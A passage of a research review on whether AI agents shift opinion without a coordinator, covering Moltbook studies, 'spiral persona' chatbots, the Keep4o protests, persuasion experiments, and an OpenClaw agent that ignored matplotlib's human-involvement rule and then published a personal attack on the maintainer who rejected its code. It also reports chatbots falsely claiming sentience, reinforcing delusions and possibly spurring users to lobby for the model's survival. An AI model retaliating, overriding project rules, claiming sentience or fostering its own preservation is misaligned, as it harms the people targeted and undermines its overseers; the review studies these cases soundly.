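- The shutdown itself makes timing irregular. An account with 19 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores about 1.45. Li describes removing intervals of under one second but doesn't mention removing this gap. If it stayed in, accounts that posted before the shutdown and soon after it would look human-influenced because of the shutdown.

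The length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper's methods section are about 68 hours apart. Elsewhere the paper mentions a start on 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. Li finished the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

The 54.8% is therefore best read as the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing. It is unknown how many of these accounts posted because a person prompted them. Human prompting alone would not show that the accounts had an organizer, because people can prompt their agents separately. Whether one person controlled many accounts matters more.

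### Six viral themes

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each one, Li searched for keywords, found the first account to use them, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in prevalence after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
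| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that started themes could be classified, and 15.3% of all classifiable accounts were autonomous. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time, so this result is very weak evidence.

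The keywords were also broad. The first "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it sophisticated enough to suggest careful human writing, but language models produce such posts easily. The drops in how common themes were are somewhat better evidence, though a theme could also have faded because its novelty wore off or because different agents came back after the shutdown.

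People probably played a large part in the stories that reached the press. Li cites evidence for this that does not depend on timing. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

"My human" is the most relevant theme for influence without an organizer. The phrase and its variants appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. Moltbook's instructions had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, and thousands of agents adopted the phrase without agreeing to do so. The suggestion was meant to get agents posting and, as far as anyone knows, not to spread a view about people and their agents. Posts prompted by the same instructions made the agents look more like a community with its own way of speaking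 than they were.

### Floods and manipulative posts

Some of the apparent consensus on Moltbook had an organizer. Li found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all comments in the first part of the study. Nearly all of their comments with a usable date came on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. Their share of comments later fell to 0.5%.

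The comments were more varied in wording than those of an ordinary account, with an average similarity of 0.16 compared with 0.26, so their wording would not have identified them. Li suggests that the operator used a range of prompts, though the variety could also come from several operators.

The same names appear in Zhang and colleagues' data. EnronEnjoyer, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote three of the platform's four highest-scoring posts, all of which urged agents to free themselves from human control. Each had between 585,000 and 731,000 points, although only about 185,000 agents posted or commented in Moltbook's first eight months. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' later data, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. The earlier scores were therefore probably fake, and Moltbook seems to have removed them.

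This also affects a finding by Zhang and colleagues, who report that posts with manipulative or otherwise hostile content scored six times as high as normal posts on average, and conclude that the platform rewarded attacks. Four top posts account for at least half of these attack posts' points. The scores therefore largely reflect the work of very few accounts, which makes them a poor measure of what agents liked.

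*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined manipulation more broadly, using a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days. The model labeled 18.3% of the posts as harmful. Most of these were manipulative (12.9% of all posts), meaning that they used false authority, urgency or emotional pressure to steer beliefs or behavior. Another 3.7% of all posts were openly hostile, and 1.5% were malicious, such as scams or attempts to obtain passwords.

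10a Labs cautions that the manipulative category probably includes too many posts. Reviewers disagreed with the model's labels most often in that category, and agents' dramatic way of writing about freedom or obedience can resemble manipulation. The rate for malicious posts is more reliable because a security expert checked them. Harmful posts also appeared in ordinary discussions about trading or agent tools, so an agent could come across them during routine browsing.

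The team also found two bursts of spam on 31 January, totaling 7,179 posts. Nearly 5,000 copies of a slogan about agents uniting appeared in one minute. Two accounts with similar names posted all the spam, and 10a Labs thinks a single operator was probably behind both. A troll farm with hundreds of employees could not post at that speed, but repeating one slogan thousands of times is easy to spot.

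None of this shows that the posts worked. 10a Labs did not measure whether agents changed their behavior after reading them. Zhang and colleagues provide partial evidence from the replies to attack posts. About 5% went along with the post, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 17% discussed it as an interesting philosophical question. Agents that went along with a post in a reply may not have acted on it later.

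### Human-like statistics with little mutual influence

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), the largest study of Moltbook, covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October 2026. It finds many of the patterns seen on human platforms. A few posts attract huge numbers of comments while most attract almost none, and a few communities hold most of the activity. Attention also fades at about the same rate as on Twitter. A ten-hour-old post receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

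One pattern that differs is how upvotes increase with comments. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including downvotes and the author's popularity, and consider the cause an open question. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that commenting was on the agents' checklist from the start, while upvoting became an explicit step only around 1 March. This may partly explain the pattern, though the pattern appears throughout the eight months.

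Other studies looked for signs that agents affect one another and mostly found none. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents learn from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, selected the best-rated and worst-rated 30%, and checked whether the next ten posts were closer in meaning to the best-rated ones. They repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled at random. The results were nearly identical, so the votes seem to have had no effect.

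The study also compared the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the twenty it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones, and the result was much the same for random posts from the same day. Agents' writing changed a little over time, but in unrelated directions and not toward the platform's average. The most influential accounts differed from day to day.

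Conversations were shallow as well. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Zhang and colleagues found 4.1%, and Li found 1.1%. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a direct comparison with Reddit, also found that exchanges on Moltbook resembled broadcasts and that its communities differed less from one another than Reddit's did. Large discussions were a partial exception. De Marzo and colleagues found some replies to replies in most threads with at least 25 comments, though rarely long chains.

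These findings are compatible because De Marzo and colleagues measured how attention is distributed, while Li and colleagues measured whether agents change what they write. A feed that favors new posts will make attention to a post fade as it ages, even if no comment ever affects its reader. If some agents are more active than others and the ranking keeps popular posts visible, a few discussions can become huge without any persuasion. Moltbook may therefore resemble human platforms largely because their feeds work in similar ways.

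*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. This does not establish that Moltbook has lasting leaders, because attention can be that unequal even if different agents are at the top each day.

The tests for adaptation also have limits. More than half of all posts received no upvotes, so the "best-rated" posts in a group of ten were often barely distinguishable from the rest. Checking for replies to one's own posts was not on the checklist until March, so before then agents may not have seen the feedback they needed to adapt. The tests also compare the meaning of whole posts, which mainly reflects their topic, so they might miss a shift of opinion within a topic. Two posts about the same parking charge could score as very similar even if one supports it and the other opposes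 it.

The Moltbook results don't contradict the experiments in which agents settled on a common name, because those agents saw their partners' choices just before making their own and had little other information. An agent on Moltbook, by contrast, has a personality file, a checklist and a feed of unrelated posts.

### What the agents had in common

The instructions on Moltbook's server reached agents with different operators, models and personalities. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of those instructions to find six changes made in the platform's first weeks, and compared activity before and after each one.

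On 14 February, Moltbook added an instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in its largest community, m/general. Cryptocurrency promotions there fell by 83%, from about 24,000 to 4,200 a day. Their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts became rarer too. Around 1 March, agents got a new checklist with an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

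Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow the steps in the checklist and ignore recommendations. The fall in posts is consistent with this. The evidence on voting is weaker, because the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% after upvoting became a checklist step. Every agent received the new files at about the same time, so there was no control group, and other events in those weeks could explain part of each change.

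A few lines in an instruction file on one server probably changed the behavior of thousands of agents whose operators had not coordinated with each other. Such an effect can also be unintentional. Every example post in the instructions used m/general, and that community ended up with 63% of all posts, though automated cryptocurrency spam accounts for much of this. Whoever controls such a file could become an organizer by adding one sentence about an election, and the operators might never notice.

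Operators' settings reduce this uniformity. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week with the same heartbeat file. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words among agents with the same model but different personality files, and from 92 to 216 words among agents with the default personality but five different models. The personality files also strongly affected how often agents disagreed with others.

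The study had only one agent per setting, and the tersest one had instructions to speak rarely, so the exact figures mean little. It also measured style, not opinion. But it suggests that agents will differ more when operators write their own personality files than when they keep the defaults. In practice, Zerhoudi and colleagues found a good deal of uniformity. 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and these subjects were the most common topic in 80% of the communities analyzed, including those for philosophy and security.

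### Moltbook after the launch

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to Wilson and colleagues. A month earlier, OpenAI had hired Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw.

De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week around the launch and later fell by more than 90%. In early October the platform still received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active daily. Most studies of Moltbook cover only its first weeks, when floods of spam, a security breach and changing instructions affected the data. The general statistical patterns held over the eight months, but it is less certain that the findings on mutual influence still apply.

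Chirper.ai, an earlier social network for AI agents, had about 65,000 of them. In October 2026, ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), a short AI-generated notice, announced a Moltbook rival called The Collectives but did not give the number of agents that had joined.

### Influence among agents and influence on people

Moltbook offers fairly good evidence that separately run agents can act alike because they share instructions, but much less evidence that they persuade one another. Agents there mostly kept writing as their model and personality file led them to, and few exchanges went beyond a single comment. If that is typical, when a crowd of agents favors one side, the cause is more likely to be something they all started with than a debate that side won. However, an agent with a better memory, or with a checklist that includes studying the feedback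 it gets, might adapt far more.

Little is known about whether agents on Moltbook leaned toward one side of a political question. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified only 0.3% of posts and comments as political, and the studies of similarity did not measure stance. The agents had also joined a network about being agents, so their choice of topics there is weak evidence of what they would write in a local newspaper's comment section.

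Whether the agents influence the public is even less certain. None of these studies measured whether anyone changed their mind after reading Moltbook. Astroturfing also depends on readers mistaking fake supporters for real ones, and Moltbook's readers know they are looking at AI agents. A person who sees a thousand agents praise a candidate there has no reason to mistake them for voters, as might happen on Facebook or X.

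Most people saw Moltbook only through screenshots that other people had chosen and, in some cases, invented. The screenshots attracted attention, and Li reports that a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%. But people and news outlets spread them, so the episode cannot show what agents would achieve by posting directly to the public. In the best-known report of an OpenClaw agent targeting a particular person, the agent publicly attacked a software maintainer, but this happened outside Moltbook.

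## Case reports of influence that nobody appears to have directed

Agents on Moltbook wrote mostly for one another. In three other episodes, an AI agent or people attached to a chatbot addressed the general public, and at first nobody seemed to be in charge. The evidence comes largely from case reports, written after someone noticed striking events.

### The spiral personas of 2025

In spring 2025, some Reddit users said that their chatbots had woken up. They posted on the chatbots' behalf, often under a joint signature. The posts were oddly similar in dwelling on spirals, recursion, flames and the chatbot's own consciousness, and many contained strings of alchemical symbols. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, called the characters in these posts "spiral personas" after looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand.

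Lopez found almost no examples from before January 2025, a few from the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all the cases seemed to start with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated the model on 27 March, and Lopez considers that update a more likely trigger than the better-known update in late April, which made the model excessively flattering.

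The essay describes a cycle that begins when someone talks to GPT-4o at length and the conversation drifts toward mysticism, until the model writes as a named character that describes itself as aware. The user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto. Many users then start a project with it. Some publish "seeds", which are short prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others publish "spores", longer files that recreate one particular persona, or campaign for AI rights. A reader who pastes a seed into a chatbot can start the cycle again. Many of the manifestos also had the stated purpose of entering the training data of future models, which would be another way to restart the cycle.

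The evidence is strongest for the step from model to user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so much more often in longer conversations. Long conversations may lead chatbots to send such messages, or the messages may keep people talking. The participants came from a support group and news stories, so the figure doesn't generalize to ordinary users.

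*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) adds a formal model in which a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can make even a perfectly rational user confident in a false belief. If that is right, the first step doesn't require a foolish or ill user. Researchers can also test this step under controlled conditions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, which starts conversations with a chatbot from 30 set prompts, some about spiral themes or AI consciousness. A second model plays the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades the replies for consciousness claims, reinforcement of delusions and other features. Every chatbot gets the same openings, so large differences in the grades probably reflect the chatbots more than their users.

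The evidence is weakest for the step from a public post to a new user. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. This shows that a seed can produce a persona, but not how many people met theirs that way. Lopez found only a few transcripts, though they often began with a seed.

What is missing is the average number of new cases that each case causes, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, $R$. Suppose that the model by itself gives rise to $s$ cases, and that $R$ is below 1. The total, including cases caused by those cases and so on, is then

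$$s\,(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{s}{1-R}$$

and the share of all cases that come from copying is simply $R$. If $R$ is 0.1, the personas are almost entirely the work of a shared model. If it is 0.8, four cases in five come from seeds and posts. Lopez saw the phenomenon cool in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, although the seeds were still online. This points to a low $R$, but only weakly, because the model was back within days and new cases kept appearing.

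A more basic problem with the evidence is that one person found, read and classified all the accounts. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so even 2,000 spiral accounts would be about one for every 95,000 users. The true share could be much higher, since most people don't publish their conversations. Lopez names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but there was no comparison group, and these traits may be just as common among other people who write about chatbots in the same forums.

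The similarity between cases is also partly circular. Lopez treats alchemical triangles as a good sign that a persona of this kind is present, and a search guided by such signs will find accounts that look alike. Lopez argues that the themes arose independently, citing users who were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts. But people can pick up a phrase in a forum and forget where they read it. Even if these users had never seen one another's posts, their long conversations about mysticism with the same model would probably have a lot in common.

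Lopez argues that most of the personas are parasitic because they reinforced their users' false beliefs and led them to create more personas. One commenter replied that the users might have been acting out of misguided altruism, posting strange text because they believed it would help a conscious being in trouble. The commenter compared the essay to a description of Christianity that covers the churches and the style of the Bible but leaves out what Christians believe. Lopez answered that the chatbots had also given many users an inflated sense of their own importance, and that a persona can be parasitic even if its user helps it willingly.

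The reply is convincing about motives, and the Arizona voters who complained about felt-tip pens were sincere too. But sincerity doesn't show where a belief came from. A user can be sincerely concerned about a persona that describes its own suffering because the model tends to produce such descriptions.

In the earliest cases, there is no sign that anyone intended the joint effect or gave the chatbots the goal of promoting AI rights, and the conversations were separate. The later cases are less clear. A person who publishes a seed wants more personas to appear, and the seed can pass that goal to the chatbot in every conversation that starts from it. Users also founded forums and chat groups where they could agree on aims. The early cases are therefore a plausible example of influence without an organizer, while the later ones look more like a loosely organized movement. Unlike the usernames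 that agents copied on the German wikis, many of these posts took a side on a public question, but nobody knows how many readers they persuaded.

### Keep4o and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model as an option. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, and the protests reached their highest level.

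The August campaign got a company to reverse a decision, a larger demonstrable effect than most influence operations have had. Lopez wrote that GPT-4o had inspired the campaign, and doubted that its success was just luck. If Lopez is right, the model in effect led people to lobby for its survival.

Two studies collected X posts with the hashtag. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first nine days, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined eight months.

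| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482, including replies | 61,846, without replies |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Languages | English | 38 languages |
| Who sorted the posts by theme | Two researchers | GPT-4o mini, using the researcher's categories |

In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work and similar tasks, and 6% did both. Many users also objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights nearly twice as often as other posts (27.7% compared with 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the rate was 51.6%. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. But this is only a correlation, and someone angry enough to write "forced"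 may be more likely to mention rights anyway.

Wu found 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could give two reasons. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% called for access to the model. Only 12% made wider claims about rights or welfare, a category that includes the rights of people as well as those of AI. The cause that the spiral personas' users promoted was therefore a small part of Keep4o.

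Neither sample represents GPT-4o's users in general. Ten accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts in Lai's sample, which may also include automated accounts. Wu sorted the posts with a smaller model related to GPT-4o, and has so far checked only how it classified the reasons, using 200 posts. Agreement was fairly good for the main categories.

GPT-4o could have influenced the Keep4o campaign in at least three ways: its warm style could have made people fond of it, it could have suggested in conversation that they protest, and it could have drafted their posts. The first almost certainly happened, but it is a weak form of influence, because people also grow attached to products that have no opinions. Such attachment can explain Keep4o without supposing that GPT-4o argued for itself. Lai notes that users have organized against changes to Facebook and Reddit, and that users of the companion app Replika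 grieved in 2023 when it lost its erotic role-play.

If the model suggested protests or wrote the posts, the campaign was less independent of it than it looked. The two studies can't show whether this happened, because they contain public posts but not the conversations that preceded them. A user who called GPT-4o irreplaceable might have reached that view after a year of working with it, or might have posted a sentence it produced that morning, and the post would read the same. Wu says the study covers people's stated reasons, not their motives. The two explanations also overlap, since a user's own reason may be an attachment that the model's flattery helped create.

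Conversation logs from before the withdrawal would show whether the user or the model first brought up the idea of a protest. Researchers could also compare how users reacted to losing different models, since OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT together with GPT-4o in 2026. A much stronger reaction to GPT-4o would show that something about that model or its users mattered, but not whether the cause was the model's charm or its suggestions.

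Keep4o itself fails the three-question test because its participants openly shared a goal, knew about one another and meant to have a joint effect. Wu classified about 11% of the interpretable posts as collective action, such as passing on petitions. Keep4o is an ordinary protest movement, and only the influence that preceded it might qualify. If thousands of separate conversations with one model left people ready to defend it, the model was the common source of the movement's recruits, and people organized them afterwards. OpenAI presumably did not intend this.

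### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, is maintained by volunteers who require a human to be involved in every contribution of new code. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) describes how an agent on OpenClaw ignored this rule. The agent, which used the names MJ Rathbun and crabby-rathbun, submitted a code change on 9 February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it two days later because it came from an agent. The agent then published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused him of insecurity and of protecting his territory.

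The agent also posted a link to the attack under the rejected submission, with the words "Judge the code, not the coder." Willison (2026) quotes Shambaugh, who called the episode an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper." Willison thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but added that an operator could easily have prompted it.

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of blog posts about the case. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on models from several companies, and its instructions were to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you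 respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or seeing it before publication. After complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the attack.

One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It stands between two denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

The operator also published the agent's personality file. It included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down" and an instruction to support free speech, but also "Don't be an asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on.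 So even if the file explains the attack, it is unclear how much of the file came from a person.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. The main evidence for autonomy is the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's volunteers share code. According to Shambaugh's analysis, the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person would not type for that long, so this is good evidence that a program was doing the posting. As Shambaugh also recognizes, it is much weaker evidence about who chose the target, because an operator could have sent a single instruction at any time.

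The case has fewer independent sources than it appears to. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI, lists six reports of it, but four are Shambaugh's posts. News coverage of the disclosure, such as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, draws on the operator's anonymous statement. The agent's public actions are well established because they left a record on GitHub, but the only source for what the operator did or didn't say to it is the operator.

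If the operator told the truth, nobody intended the attack or gave the agent the goal of harming Shambaugh. The answer to all three questions is then no, but organizationless influence also requires many agents, and this case involved only one. A post by one angry person could have had the same effect, and the attack could not pass for the opinion of a crowd.

The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in places where people had linked directly to its post. He was giving an impression rather than a count, and people who comment are not typical readers. The attack failed in its apparent purpose, since the maintainers never accepted the code. They later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having.

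### If many agents met refusals the same way

If many agents responded to rejection like this, each would attack a different target, but all the attacks would add to the pressure to accept code from agents. The agents would not need to be in contact, because they could run on the same few models and start from the same default personality file, which in OpenClaw's case includes advice to have opinions and be resourceful.

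Manita and Amari cite security researchers who found more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet. If 4,000 agents submitted code, each was refused once a month, and one refusal in a hundred led to a personal attack, there would be 40 attacks a month. A volunteer maintainer who had read about a few of them might decide that refusing an agent isn't worth the trouble. Maintainers would then face something like a pressure campaign, although nobody was running one.

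The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, because nobody has counted how often agents quietly accept a refusal. The pressure could also backfire if maintainers adopt stricter rules or readers learn to ignore such posts, as they ignore spam.

Shambaugh sees little difference between a few people directing large swarms of agents and many poorly supervised agents going wrong by themselves. The difference may not matter much to the target of an attack, but it does matter to anyone trying to stop the attacks. Finding one operator could end a swarm's campaign, while attacks by unconnected agents would continue until someone changed the model or the default file.

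A less dramatic collective effect has already occurred at the software project curl, which paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. According to Manita and Amari, curl closed that program in February 2026 because low-quality AI-generated reports had made it impossible to keep up. The people who sent the reports presumably wanted the reward and did not intend to end the program. Together, separate users with similar tools and the same incentive changed what an institution did, though they did it by using up its time rather than by changing anyone's opinion.

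The Shambaugh case also shows that separate AI errors need not favor the same side. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that attributed to Shambaugh quotations he had never said or written. The site admitted that AI had generated them. Within days, two unconnected AI systems had put false material about the same person into the public record. But the agent tried to discredit Shambaugh in its post, while one of the invented quotations was a warning about what AI agents can do to people's reputations.

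### Possibility, frequency and cause

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. The matplotlib case shows that an agent with a fairly ordinary personality file can publish a personal attack, whether or not someone told it to. Case reports can also describe a mechanism in enough detail for others to test. For example, anyone can paste a seed into a chatbot and see whether a spiral persona appears.

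These reports can't be used to estimate how often such things happen, because they lack a denominator. Lopez had no count of the conversations that stayed ordinary, and Shambaugh had no count of the agents that accepted a refusal. Larger collections of cases have the same gap. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling gathered by the Human Line Project. That number depends on how many people have heard of the project as well as on how many have been harmed, and cases strange enough to attract attention are more likely to be included.

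Reports of single incidents are also often wrong in their details. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 records of incidents involving AI agents with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 of the records and found two more that the sources contradicted. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

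To establish a cause, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blamed and one without it, and ran agents on both. For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard present}] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard removed}]$$

where the researchers set the hazard themselves and keep everything else the same. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it.

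The matplotlib case would suit this method. Researchers could give agents the published personality file, have a simulated maintainer refuse their code and count the attacks, then repeat the test without the line "Don't stand down". A clear difference would show that the line can cause such attacks, but not that it caused this one, because the operator's private messages would still be missing.

Spiral personas are harder to test because they involve many users who may have copied one another. A model update on 27 March 2025 allows a partial test. Researchers could select accounts by a fixed rule, have readers classify them without knowing when the posts appeared, and check whether new personas became more common just after the update. Lopez noticed a rise at about that time but knew the posts' dates while reading them.

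The most direct experiment would be to start thousands of fresh conversations with the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, without any seeds, and count how many produce a spiral persona. Outsiders can't do this. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the updated GPT-4o from its developer service in February 2026, and that the latest dated version available there is from November 2024, before the personas appeared.

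## Whether unorganized output changes what people think

Unlike case reports, surveys and experiments can measure how often AI output affects people and by how much.

Agents that lean the same way could change what people see, what they think others believe, what they believe themselves, and what they do. Some of these can change without the others. If agents fill a town's online forum with posts against the parking charge, a resident who supports the charge might read them, conclude that most neighbors oppose it, and stay away from the council meeting for fear of being outnumbered, while still supporting the charge.

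Similar output is not evidence of any of these effects, because even ten thousand matching posts do nothing if nobody sees them. The effects of organized campaigns are also uncertain. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

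### The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016

The best-studied real case is the Internet Research Agency's campaign, which a central office staffed and directed. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 1,496 US Twitter users with the contents of their feeds. The polling firm YouGov asked them about their views in April 2016 and again just before the election, and later asked how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts the users followed and counted those from accounts Twitter had linked to foreign campaigns. They could tell which posts appeared in a user's feed, but not which ones the user read.

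In the last month before the election, the average feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. But 10% of users accounted for 98% of the exposure to the Russian posts, and the typical user's feed had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favored Trump.

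Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For votes, the best estimate was a 0.18-point loss for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

For 17 of the 18 attitude measures, the study could rule out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Its null result therefore excludes a dramatic change of views on those measures, but not a small one. The 0.2 threshold is about twenty times the effect that a field experiment cited in the study found for targeted issue advertising.

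Posts on Twitter probably did not decide the 2016 election, even at the upper end of the estimate, a 0.78-point switch from Clinton to Trump among users. About 21% of US adults used Twitter, so if nobody else was affected, that switch would have changed the national margin by about a third of a point. Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win, and a change of that size in each state would have flipped only Michigan. Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points and the other two by more than 0.7.

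The study can't rule out effects of the agency's work on other platforms, or of the hacking that accompanied it. Exposure also wasn't random, so other differences between people who saw many Russian posts and those who saw few could have hidden an effect. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election.

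The study has two further limits as evidence about agents without an organizer. The Russian posts were a small part of what people saw, whereas agents run by thousands of operators could produce a much larger part. The study also compares people with more and less exposure, so it would miss even a large effect if a popular model's lean reached everyone about equally.

### What AI can do when told to persuade

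Experiments avoid the problem of nonrandom exposure by randomly assigning what people see. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. In the main conditions, the model had instructions to persuade the person to take a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

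On average, the persuasive conditions moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original effect. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

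Most posts on a social network are not conversations, so the study's test of single messages is more relevant to agents that post. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. This implies that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points, which is a lot for a minute of reading. But the readers were in a paid survey and had little else to look at.

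Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that newer models out-persuaded elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The models' advantage over coached debaters disappeared when they had to write at human speed and length, so it seems to come mostly from the amount of information they can deliver.

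When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The same study measured behavior by giving people a £1 bonus and asking whether they would donate any of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect. Donating part of a small bonus is also much easier than changing a vote.

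Loyalty to a candidate seems harder to shift than a view on a policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* experiment with more than 2,000 participants. A chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes.

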